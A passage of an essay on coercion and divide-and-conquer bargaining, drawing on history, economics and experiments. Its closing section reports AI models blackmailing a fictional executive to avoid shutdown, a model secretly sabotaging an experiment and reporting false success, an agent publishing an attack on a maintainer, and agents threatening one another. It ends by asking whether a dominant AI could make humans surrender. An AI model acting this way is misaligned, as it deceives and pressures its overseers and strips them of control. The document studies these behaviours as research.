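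A sincere coercer can also lose control of its forces. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly's concluding chapter, describes how a German commander threatened in 1940 to destroy Rotterdam from the air if it did not surrender. The city was surrendering when the bombers arrived, but his order to hold them back had reached the airbase too late, and they dropped sixty tons of bombs.

Governments often make several demands at once, which gives them a reason to keep punishing a target that has met only one. South Africa's apartheid government was under pressure to end both its nuclear programme and apartheid. Its leaders concluded that signing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty would bring no relief from economic sanctions. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, but Congress then passed comprehensive sanctions over apartheid.

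A concession can also reveal something that makes the coercer angrier. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its weapons of mass destruction programmes but admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew. Sanctions continued, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and stopped cooperating.

Pauly recommends that coercers attach a separate punishment to each demand, restrain allies and politicians who might wreck a deal, and reveal to the target what they already know. He counts 21 attempts to make governments limit nuclear weapons work by threatening sanctions or force. Fifteen won concessions, about twice the usual rate for coercion. However, he counts even partial and temporary concessions, and he tests his theory with case studies rather than with this total.

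### Libya disarms, 2003

Libya had been trying to develop nuclear weapons with little technical success, using equipment from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, around the time of the invasion of Iraq. On 19 December, six days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Many people concluded that the war in Iraq had frightened Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, into a deal.

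Pauly thinks fear only partly explains why Gaddafi disarmed. Throughout the talks, Gaddafi suspected that Britain and the United States meant to disarm him and attack anyway. The invasion of Iraq and Saddam's capture made their threat more believable, but he responded to both by asking for more assurance. British and American officials spent months providing it. They kept likely opponents of a deal out of the talks, and they showed the Libyans intelligence from inside Khan's network so that Gaddafi could see that a confession would reveal little they didn't already know.

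The argument is persuasive about the delay but less so about the decision. Pauly himself accepts that the invasion made Gaddafi willing to explore a bargain. Much of the evidence comes from British and American participants, who have some reason to remember their diplomacy as decisive, and Libya's archives may not have survived its civil war.

That war began in 2011, when Gaddafi tried to crush an uprising. William Burns, an American diplomat who had negotiated with Libya, phoned his old counterpart Musa Kusa and warned him that it would not end well. Kusa sighed and said, "I know." American and British aircraft helped the rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him in October.

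Pauly says the two governments broke their promise. Their defenders can answer that the bargain was about weapons and did not permit Gaddafi to attack his own people. But a ruler considering a similar offer would want to know whether it would keep him alive, and Gaddafi was killed less than eight years after accepting his. It is unclear whether the weapons programme would have saved him, since it had never come close to producing a bomb.

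### What other governments said about Libya

In May 2018 John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for disarming North Korea. North Korean state media replied that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and "then swallowed it up by force". A vice foreign minister, Choe Son-hui, said that her country had made heavy sacrifices for its strength so as not to end up like Libya. The ruling party's newspaper told readers at home that compromise with imperialists was "essentially a death sentence".

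These statements were also convenient. North Korea had tested its first nuclear device in 2006, five years before Gaddafi fell, so his fate can't explain why it wanted the bomb. But his fate may well have made North Korea harder to persuade to disarm, much as the massacre at Naarden made other Dutch towns less willing to surrender. Ukraine's experience is a similar warning. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, among others. Russia then annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

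Iran, however, made a nuclear deal with the United States only four years after Gaddafi's death.

### Iran, 2003–2026

Asked in 2003 what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq, an American official answered "Take a number," a threat that came with no assurance. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work that year anyway, which counts against the idea that coercion always needs an assurance. Pauly replies that the concession was only partial, that some of the work continued in secret, and that Iran soon began seeking assurances.

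The first section's arithmetic allows for such cases, because a country facing a terrible enough threat needs little trust in the terms to yield. If a country values freedom at 100, surrender on terms that are kept at 60, and defeat at 40, and has a 0.1 chance of holding out, it will yield only if it believes the chance that the terms will be kept is above 0.77. If it values defeat at 0, a chance of 0.17 is enough.

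The 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme, fits Pauly's theory better. He finds that Iran entered negotiations only after a credible threat of Israeli air strikes had receded, the opposite of what a theory based on threats alone would predict. The Obama administration negotiated over the nuclear programme but not over Iran's missiles or foreign policy. It separated the sanctions on each issue so that it could lift the nuclear ones. It also secured a law that limited Congress's ability to interfere with sanctions relief.

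None of this bound the next president. In 2018 Donald Trump left the agreement and reimposed the sanctions.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two days before American and Iranian officials were due to hold more talks, and American bombers joined in nine days later. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. These wars are hard to interpret as evidence. Iran had not accepted the American demands in June 2025, so the bombing can be seen as a threat carried out, which should make later threats more believable. But Iran had also seen one agreement end in renewed sanctions and then been attacked in the middle of talks, so it would have had good reason to doubt that a second agreement would protect it. Without records of its leaders' private discussions, nobody can tell how much that doubt affected their decisions.

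### Ways to make a promise believable

Of the methods below, only a record of restraint has experimental support. Support for the others comes from case studies, a few statistics, or theory.

- The coercer can build a record of keeping its promises. One good example was enough to change minds in the experiment about China. A coercer with no past, such as an AI making its first demands of humans, would have no record to show.
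- It can limit its demands and give each one its own punishment. The Iranian agreement of 2015 supports this, as does the failure to separate issues in South Africa.
- It can tell the target what it already knows. Libya is the main evidence in favour, and Iraq shows what may happen otherwise.
- A third party can guarantee the bargain. Pauly cites Barbara Walter's argument that outside powers can end civil wars this way, but few could hold a great power to its word. In September 2023 the United States let 6 billion dollars of Iranian oil money move to Qatar in exchange for five detainees. Iran released them. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel in October, Washington got Qatar to freeze the money again.
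- The two sides can exchange concessions in stages. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and six months later the United States withdrew its own from Turkey, as it had secretly promised. Stages help less if each one leaves the target weaker, as Carthage found when it gave up its weapons.
- The coercer can arrange to suffer if it cheats, for instance by making its promise in public. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro cite evidence that leaders lose support at home when they enter a conflict after promising to stay out. That is little use against a leader whose supporters want the promise broken, and Trump had campaigned against the Iranian agreement.
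- The coercer can choose a threat that loses its force when the target complies. In 2016 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, threatened to put Syrian refugees on buses to Europe unless the European Union helped pay for them. The money went towards housing and feeding the refugees in Turkey, which made the threat harder to carry out. Pauly offers this as an illustration, and nobody yet knows how often such threats are available.

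## Better terms for those who give in first

In each of the 210 ultimatums that Sechser collected, one state threatened another. A conqueror who faces several defenders can also reward one of them for giving up. That may leave the rest too weak to refuse his demands, even if all the defenders would have done better by resisting together.

Two towns, Aston and Barton, must each choose whether to resist or submit. Each gets 10 if both resist, a town that resists alone gets −20, and a town that submits gets 0. With no bonus on offer, each town should resist if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to resist, and submit otherwise.

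Now the conqueror offers Aston a bonus of 11 for submitting. Aston accepts whatever Barton does, because even a successful joint defence would bring it only 10. Barton can foresee that it would be resisting alone, so it submits for nothing. The conqueror gives up only 11 to take both towns, although their freedom was worth 20 to them together.

If he had to offer both towns the same bonus, he would need to pay 11 twice to be certain. But if he can approach them one at a time, he may get both for almost nothing. He offers Aston 1, and Aston knows that if it refuses, he will offer Barton 11. Barton would accept, and Aston would be left alone. So Aston takes the 1, and Barton then gets nothing. (This works only if the two towns are worth more than 11 to him, since otherwise Aston needn't believe in the second offer.)

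A conqueror may not have to give up much to reward early submission. Sennacherib gave Ashdod, which had submitted early, towns he had taken from Judah, and Chinggis Khan gave some of his first allies royal brides.

Aston still has to trust him. If Aston thinks there is a 0.9 chance that he will pay, a bonus just above 11 is enough, but at 0.3 he has to promise more than 33. Paying in advance helps only a little, because nobody can stop him from taking the money back once Barton has fallen. Mytilene's envoys made a similar complaint about Athens.

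### Why each surrender makes the next one cheaper

Economists call a bargain's effect on people outside it an externality. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyses one party who contracts separately with many others, when each contract affects those who did not sign it. The others could be buyers, shareholders or, in principle, individual humans receiving offers from an AI. When the offers are public, Segal traces the resulting waste to each contract's effect on what others get if they refuse. If Aston surrenders, Barton loses 20 by refusing instead of possibly gaining 10. Utica's surrender to Rome similarly made refusal worse for Carthage.

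With more than two defenders, the conqueror can offer each successive one less. Suppose there are ten towns, and freedom is worth 10 to each while all ten are free, but 2 less for every town that surrenders. The conqueror offers the first town slightly more than 10, the next slightly more than 8, and so on down to 2. Once these five have surrendered, freedom is worth nothing to the other five, and they submit for almost nothing. His offers total a little over 30, while the towns have lost freedom that was worth 100.

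Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, find much the same pattern in a model where refusing is worth more when more people remain free. The party making the offers first approaches several people at once with good terms, which vary from person to person. It then approaches the others one by one with sharply worse terms. If it can return to the same people repeatedly, they can sometimes hold out for a while, but they eventually give in and end up worse off than if everyone had stayed free.

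An obvious countermeasure is to ban special offers. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, finds that the effect depends on whether people become more or less eager to sign as others sign. Defenders who rely on one another become more eager, because a shrinking alliance protects them less. Under a ban, the conqueror would have to offer 22 instead of 11 to be certain that Aston and Barton surrender. If it could not offer that much, they could still resist together.

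### Exclusive contracts

Antitrust law has a well-studied example. A monopolist sells to two buyers. A more efficient rival wants to enter the market but can cover its fixed costs only by selling to both. The monopolist pays one buyer to promise not to buy from anyone else. The rival then stays away, and both buyers keep paying the monopoly price. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley called this "naked exclusion" in 1991, because the contract's only purpose is to keep the rival out.

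*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) gives a numerical example. Each buyer gets 500 if the rival enters and 165 if it doesn't, so each loses 335 if the rival stays out. The monopolist makes 500 if it keeps the rival out and 50 if it fails, so it can spend up to 450 on exclusion. That is less than the 670 needed to compensate both buyers but more than enough to compensate one.

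From the 1950s, scholars of the Chicago School argued that a monopolist could never profit from buying exclusivity just to exclude a better rival, because buyers would demand too much for it. The gap in that argument is that the monopolist doesn't have to pay every buyer. *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo, 2015) reports that American courts now weigh the harm from each exclusive contract against its benefits. They generally side with the seller unless its contracts close off at least 30 to 40 per cent of the market.

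### Two-tier takeover bids

Segal's 1997 draft also covers takeovers. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each under its current managers. A bidder offers $105 a share for 51 per cent of the company and announces that, once in control, it will force out the remaining shareholders at $85 a share.

A small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed should offer to sell, to avoid getting only 85 dollars for every share. One who expects it to fail loses nothing by offering. So everyone offers, the bidder buys 51 per cent of each holding at the high price and the rest at the low one, and shareholders receive an average of about 95 dollars for each share worth 100.

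Bids like this were common in the United States in the early 1980s. In 1985 Mesa Petroleum offered cash for enough shares to reach a majority of the oil company Unocal, and planned to give the other shareholders risky debt instead. The Delaware Supreme Court considered the bid coercive and allowed Unocal's directors to buy shares at a higher price from everyone except Mesa. The following year the federal securities regulator required anyone making a tender offer to open it to all shareholders and pay each of them the highest price paid to any of them.

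That rule covers a single offer, so a bidder can still pay less in a later merger. Several American states passed laws to protect shareholders who have not sold by then. Federal rules also require offers to stay open for at least 20 business days. If a bidder is offered more shares than it wants, it must buy the same proportion of each seller's shares, so shareholders gain nothing by selling on the first day.

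British and European rules go further. In Britain, anyone who acquires 30 per cent of a company's votes normally has to offer to buy all the other shares at the highest price they have recently paid. A successful bidder also has to keep its offer open for another two weeks, so shareholders can wait to see whether the bid succeeds and then sell on the same terms. The rule is designed to remove the pressure that a conqueror creates by giving latecomers worse terms.

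### What people do in the laboratory

In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) had volunteers play a monopolist and two buyers. Some monopolists had to make both buyers the same offer, while others could make each buyer a different one. The researchers also varied whether the buyers could exchange messages before deciding, and whether a person or a computer chose the offers.

Exclusion was surprisingly easy. When the buyers received equal offers but could not communicate, they often failed to refuse together, although doing so would have made both better off. They also accepted more often when a person chose the offers than when a computer repeated a human seller's pattern of offers. Landeo suggests that buyers reciprocate when a person makes them an offer that looks fair.

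Messages helped the buyers exclude the rival less often and get better offers when the monopolist had to treat them equally. But when it could treat them differently, it responded to the messages with more divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion rose again.

Boone and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 198 students in Copenhagen, who could not exchange messages. Each group played twenty rounds with changing partners.

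| How the monopolist made its offers | Exclusion rate in theory | Exclusion rate observed | Average cost of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both buyers at once | Anything from 0 to 100% | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers at once | 100% | 59% | 254 |
| One buyer after the other, offers public | 100% | 81% | 248 |
| One buyer after the other, first offer secret | 100% | 74% | 261 |

Being free to make different offers hardly mattered by itself, since the difference between 53 and 59 per cent could easily be chance. Approaching the buyers in turn did have an effect. In the simultaneous game, monopolists who bought off one buyer and gave the other almost nothing earned 119 on average, while those who made other combinations of offers earned 183. Moderate offers to both buyers were cheaper and often frightened at least one into signing.

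The sequential games also went less smoothly for the monopolist than the theory predicts. The first buyer should have accepted 0 or 1, for the same reason that Aston should. In fact first buyers almost never accepted less than 35, and monopolists offered them more than 180 on average. Once the first buyer had signed, the average offer to the second fell to about 5. People will turn down an insulting offer even when the arithmetic tells them to accept, so a conqueror should expect to pay his first ally a good deal more than the minimum. (The students were playing for about 19 euros each. A town facing a massacre might swallow the insult.)

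### When the attack may not concern you

Aston and Barton both know that the conqueror wants to take them both, but a country whose neighbour is under attack may not know whether it is next. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models this uncertainty. Nobody receives a bonus in the model. The bystander stays out of the fight because the attacker may have wanted only the first victim.

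Only the attacker knows how much it would gain from conquering each country, on a scale from 0 to 1, but everyone knows it would gain more from the victim than from the bystander. Each attack reduces its payoff by *c*. The victim either surrenders or fights, and the bystander sees this before deciding whether to join in. The attacker wins with probability *p*₂ against both countries and with a higher probability, *p*₁, against one alone. A country loses ℓ if it is conquered and *d* if it fights.

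Suppose *p*₂ is 0.2, *p*₁ is 0.9, ℓ is 100 and *d* is 20. Each country then loses 40 on average if the two fight together, 100 if it surrenders, and 110 if it fights alone. A bystander who was sure of being next would join, and the victim, expecting help, would fight. The bystander can see the victim fighting before it commits, so neither country has to rely on the other being brave.

A bystander who isn't sure has to estimate φ(*c*), the chance that it too is worth attacking, given that the attacker found the victim worth attacking. Staying out costs it φ(*c*) × ℓ on average, so it stays out if

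φ(*c*) ≤ κ, where κ = (*p*₂ℓ + *d*) / ℓ

With these numbers κ is 0.4. If the attacker's two gains are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, φ(*c*) is (1 − *c*) / (1 + *c*). When *c*, the cost of an attack, is 0.2, φ is about 0.67, so the bystander joins and division fails. When *c* is 0.6, φ is 0.25, so the bystander can stay out, and the victim then surrenders rather than fight alone.

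This is paradoxical, because a heavier penalty for attacking should make an attack less of a threat. But an attacker who accepts a severe penalty to seize one province probably has a special reason to want it, which reassures the neighbours. In this example, joint resistance deters every attack when the penalty is between 0.2 and about 0.43. Just above that, the bystander can stay out, and the chance of an attack jumps from zero to about 0.82. Making aggression more shameful can therefore make it more common, though beyond the jump, heavier penalties reduce attacks again.

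The jump depends on the victims dividing whenever they can. At a cost of 0.6 they could just as well expect each other to fight, and then there would be no attack. The jump remains when Che and colleagues make the attacker unsure which will happen. Their historical cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. The model also leaves out the strength a conqueror gains from each victim, as the Mongols did from their levies. That added strength would give a bystander more reason to join early.

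### Speeches and treaties

An attacker can try to change the bystander's estimate by talking. In 1938 Hitler presented his claim to the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, as a limited grievance about the Germans who lived there. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Volodymyr Zelenskyy argued the opposite to European audiences, saying that the weapons aimed at Ukraine were already pointed at its neighbours.

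Such speeches can sway a rational listener if they reveal something true about what the attacker wants. Suppose an attack costs 0.2 and the bystander learns that the attacker values the victim at least 0.5 more than it values the bystander. The bystander's estimate of the probability that it will be attacked next falls from 0.67 to 0.36, just under κ, so it stays out. Che and colleagues assume the signal is truthful, which Hitler's was not, but they suggest that a false story can still work on people who badly want to believe it. Britain's reasons at Munich are hard to separate, though, and Che and colleagues acknowledge other scholars' argument that appeasement was largely a way to buy time.

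Treaties change the calculation more directly. Under a neutrality treaty between the attacker and the bystander, whichever of them breaks it incurs a penalty, and under a defence pact between the two threatened countries, the one that abandons the other does. The table shows the model's results for both, using the numbers above and assuming that the victims divide whenever they can.

| Treaty | Cost of an attack | Bystander's estimate that it is next | What the bystander does | Chance of an attack on the victim | Chance of an attack on the bystander |
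|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.67 | Joins | 0 | 0 |
| Neutrality, penalty of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.38 | Stays out | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.25 | Stays out | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Defence pact, penalty above 15 | 0.6 | 0.25 | Joins | 0 | 0 |

The neutrality treaty leads the bystander to stay out, which removes the joint resistance that had protected both countries. The bystander's chance of being attacked rises from zero to 0.36, even though the treaty gives the aggressor more to lose from such an attack. Che and colleagues compare this with the German–Soviet pact of 1939, which made the attack on Poland easier to see as a limited war. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

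The defence pact makes abandoning an ally worse for the bystander than fighting, so the bystander fights even though it still thinks it probably isn't next. Other alliances can make a bystander less willing to fight for the first victim, because it expects powerful allies to help if it is attacked later.

### Keeping defenders together

A pledge between defenders forces a conqueror to offer more to split them, though a rich enough conqueror can still do it. If Aston would lose 5 by making a separate peace, the bonus has to exceed 15. Barton can push the required bonus higher by sharing what it gains from the alliance. It could promise Aston up to 10 to stay, and the conqueror would then have to outbid the full 20 that freedom is worth to both towns. Aston has to trust Barton to pay, which is easier to arrange before an army arrives. Vienna, unlike Famagusta, had its allies' promises in time.

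Defenders also need to know what the others have been offered and what they intend to do. In *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, Landeo and Spier (2012) found that buyers held out more often, and got better offers, when the would-be rival could send them messages. A besieged town might do the same if it heard from a relieving army. But secrecy doesn't always favour the one making the offers. In the 2008 version of their earlier paper, they report that secret offers weakened the monopolist, perhaps because a buyer who can't see that the other has accepted has less reason to give up.

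Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested what helps two players resist a leader together when one of them profits from the other's loss. The leader can take 6 units from one player, the victim. Half of that is destroyed, the leader keeps 2, and the other player, the beneficiary, gets 1. The leader fails only if the victim and the beneficiary both pay to resist. A selfish beneficiary never would, but some people will give up money to stop what they see as an injustice.

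Playing the game repeatedly helped less than one might expect. Leaders remembered which beneficiaries had resisted and made them the next victims, and they still tried to divide the other two players at least half the time. Beneficiaries resisted more when the researchers shuffled the players' labels so that the leader could not tell who had resisted. Private messages also helped, especially when the beneficiary said it would resist. In a later experiment, reported in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when players could write whatever they liked instead of sending more restricted messages.

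These results favour hiding names from the conqueror but not from one's allies. Leiden's town secretary, who demanded signed votes, seems to have understood that allies should know each other's names.

Penalties for making a separate deal have to be in place before anyone makes one. The kings who attacked Gibeon were too late, because it already had a new protector.

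## How AI models make and answer threats in tests

In Cason and Mui's experiments, human volunteers played the leaders who set their subjects against each other. Researchers have since run comparable tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In these tests, models have threatened imaginary countries, a fictional executive and each other. The results show that models can write a surrender-or-else offer and refuse one, but not that any system could enforce such an offer against a society.

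### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. One country had more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

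On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, and then publicly signalled an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty options that ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 picked a lower option and a random accident that Payne had built into the game escalated it to full-scale war.

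Most threats failed. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the other side de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. Opponents also de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear moves, which included just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's popular account of the study, gives 25 per cent as the rate after tactical nuclear use, but the paper gives lower figures for this, 18 per cent in one place and 4 out of 28 cases in another.

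De-escalating also requires much less than the full compliance that Sechser counted in his collection of ultimatums, since a model could de-escalate by fighting a little less hard. In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options ranging from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to yield. A simpler explanation is that the game's scoring never rewarded a side for yielding. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Complete surrender meant unconditional withdrawal and reparations, and the winner had no option to grant the loser terms. Yielding was therefore worth no more than fighting and losing, so the models had as little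 reason to surrender as a town whose conqueror offered it nothing in return.

The prompts pushed the same way. Separate prompts told the models that allies would defect if the leader backed down, that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and that, despite the taboo on nuclear weapons, all options must be considered when the alternative was the end of the nation. The 95 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often these models would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which uses a simpler crisis game, notes that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch.

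### What deadlines did

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of its six games with deadlines.

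GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game that had one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, when it was behind, it reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a tactical nuclear strike, and won. The Aduatuci had a reason to surrender before Caesar's ram touched their wall, because surrendering later would have been worse. Payne's deadlines instead gave the side that was behind a strong reason to gamble, because they made its defeat certain without making surrender any better.

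The deadline games also used different stories from the open-ended ones, including the two about annihilation and the end of the nation, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. Comparing four games with eight also can't establish much about a model's character, and newer models have replaced all three. No people played the game, so there is no human baseline. Payne does cite earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

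The public signals may be the study's most useful evidence on whether to trust an AI's terms. Claude accurately announced its low-level actions 84 per cent of the time. But when it carried out a nuclear test, made a nuclear threat or launched a limited nuclear strike, it had announced something milder 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adjust. By signalling accurately while little was at stake, Claude had built up the kind of good record that made promises more believable in the experiment about China.

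### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested what models would do if someone was about to shut them down. *Agentic Misalignment*, its paper on the tests, describes how researchers put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to wipe and replace the model at five o'clock that day.

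Claude Opus 4 wrote to the executive that if he went ahead with the wipe, his wife and superiors would receive detailed evidence of the affair. It continued: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

That is a complete act of compellence, with a threat, a deadline and an assurance. The assurance is the weakest part, because if the executive gave in, the model would keep running with the same secret and could make another demand the next day. The threat is also flawed, because the model couldn't send emails after being wiped. It would have to send them beforehand or arrange for them to go out later, and announcing its plan gave the executive a good reason to shut it down early.

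The table shows how often each model attempted blackmail in 100 runs. In the first column, the model was instructed to serve American interests and its replacement had different aims. In the second, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement shared the company's priorities.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
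| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

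No model attempted blackmail when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals.

The researchers deliberately closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who might take over his job agreed with him. The researchers also kept rewriting the prompts to bring out bad behaviour in two of the Claude models, so the ranking in the table means little. The rates measure how often a model will send a threat when that appears to be its only option, not how often it would come up with one when it had other options or whether a real executive would comply.

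To check whether the models were just playing along with an obvious test, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests the artificial setting may have lowered the rates, though Anthropic warns that what a model writes about its reasoning may not be what drives its behaviour.

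### Newer models

Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the earlier failures to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered models acting on their own. They think models treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories usually do.

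Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI passing up similar temptations, but the model's rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

A perfect score may show only that a model has learned the test. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios much like it, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models. The later models were not trained on such scenarios, so their scores are better evidence of how they behave elsewhere, although their training data may well have included descriptions of the test.

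In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of failure in models from six developers. In one scenario, a research team overruled an AI agent's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one run, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would restart it, so it replaced the data with zeros and reported success.

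The model made no threat because it could act without anyone's agreement. In Schelling's terms, this was brute force rather than coercion. Lynch and colleagues were looking for new failures, though, so blackmail hasn't necessarily disappeared just because their main examples don't include it.

They also mention a real incident in which a volunteer who helps maintain widely used software rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent published an article attacking him to make him change his mind. This was clumsy compellence, because the agent punished him first and so had much less left to threaten him with.

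### AI agents threatening each other

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructed AI agents to influence other AI agents by persuasion, deception or threats. In most of the tests, one agent asked another to approve something that it should have rejected. Instructions to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, instructions to persuade by 19, and instructions to threaten by only 6.

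Some models rarely made threats. Claude Opus 4.6 made them in 17 of 2,221 runs, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made them in nearly every run of the approval tests. The agents that received threats were hard to intimidate. When they refused after a threat, they called it coercion 80 per cent of the time, and usually added that it had not affected their decision.

Agents that approved after a threat never gave the threat as their reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments made alongside the threat may have convinced the agents, or may have let them give in without seeming to back down, much as a breach in the wall gave a fortress governor an excuse to surrender.

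Threats worked better when two agents were arranging a meeting for their users. An agent with instructions to threaten got the time it wanted in 53.5 per cent of runs, against 2.7 per cent for one that negotiated fairly. But 44.7 per cent of the talks broke down with no meeting, often because the threatening agent turned down a compromise. (These talks also had a lower limit on the number of messages, which may have inflated that figure.)

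We shouldn't expect people to be as steady as an AI agent in a test. The agent loses nothing it could suffer from losing when it ignores a threat, while the people of Zarnuq stood to lose their lives and homes.

A conqueror who makes separate offers also has to work out what each defender wants and set the terms to match. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that AI negotiators could describe the other side's preferences accurately but did not reliably use that knowledge to get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the outcomes. Later models may not have this weakness, but it would have made the tested models bad at dividing Aston from Barton with separate offers.

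In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues try to make threats less harmful to the target. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could make his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refused and she burned it, Bob would be unharmed.

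Researchers tested this on 101 invented threats. Telling a model to adopt the extra goal worked much less well than giving it extra training or having it translate the harmless threat into the harmful one before answering. The approach also requires Alice to believe that the agent really cares about the burnt money, and to want the advertisements only as leverage. A besieger who means to storm the town anyway would have no reason to accept the substitute.

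### Would people give in to an AI?

Very few studies seem to have tested whether people comply with threats or ultimatums from an AI. The closest experiments are about trust, belief and cooperation.

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Most played against a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. Letting them chat with it before playing raised their cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent, and they then cooperated with it at least as much as with another person. People kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

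So people will readily make a deal with a machine and may be slow to punish it for breaking one. But this chatbot opened by cooperating and rarely cheated first, so these results don't show how people would have treated a chatbot that opened with a threat.

People may also defer to what an AI predicts. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that participants were more likely to forgo a guaranteed reward when they believed that an AI, rather than a random system, was predicting their choice. If that deference extends to warnings, people might believe an AI that told them they could not hold out, whether or not it was right. However, the participants gave up only a small reward, so the finding may not apply to a decision as serious as surrendering a city.

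Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when backed by automated systems, because humans then have less control over whether to carry them out. In those scenarios, a human government still makes the threat, and others can still ask it to call the threat off.

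## Could a dominant AI induce humans to surrender?

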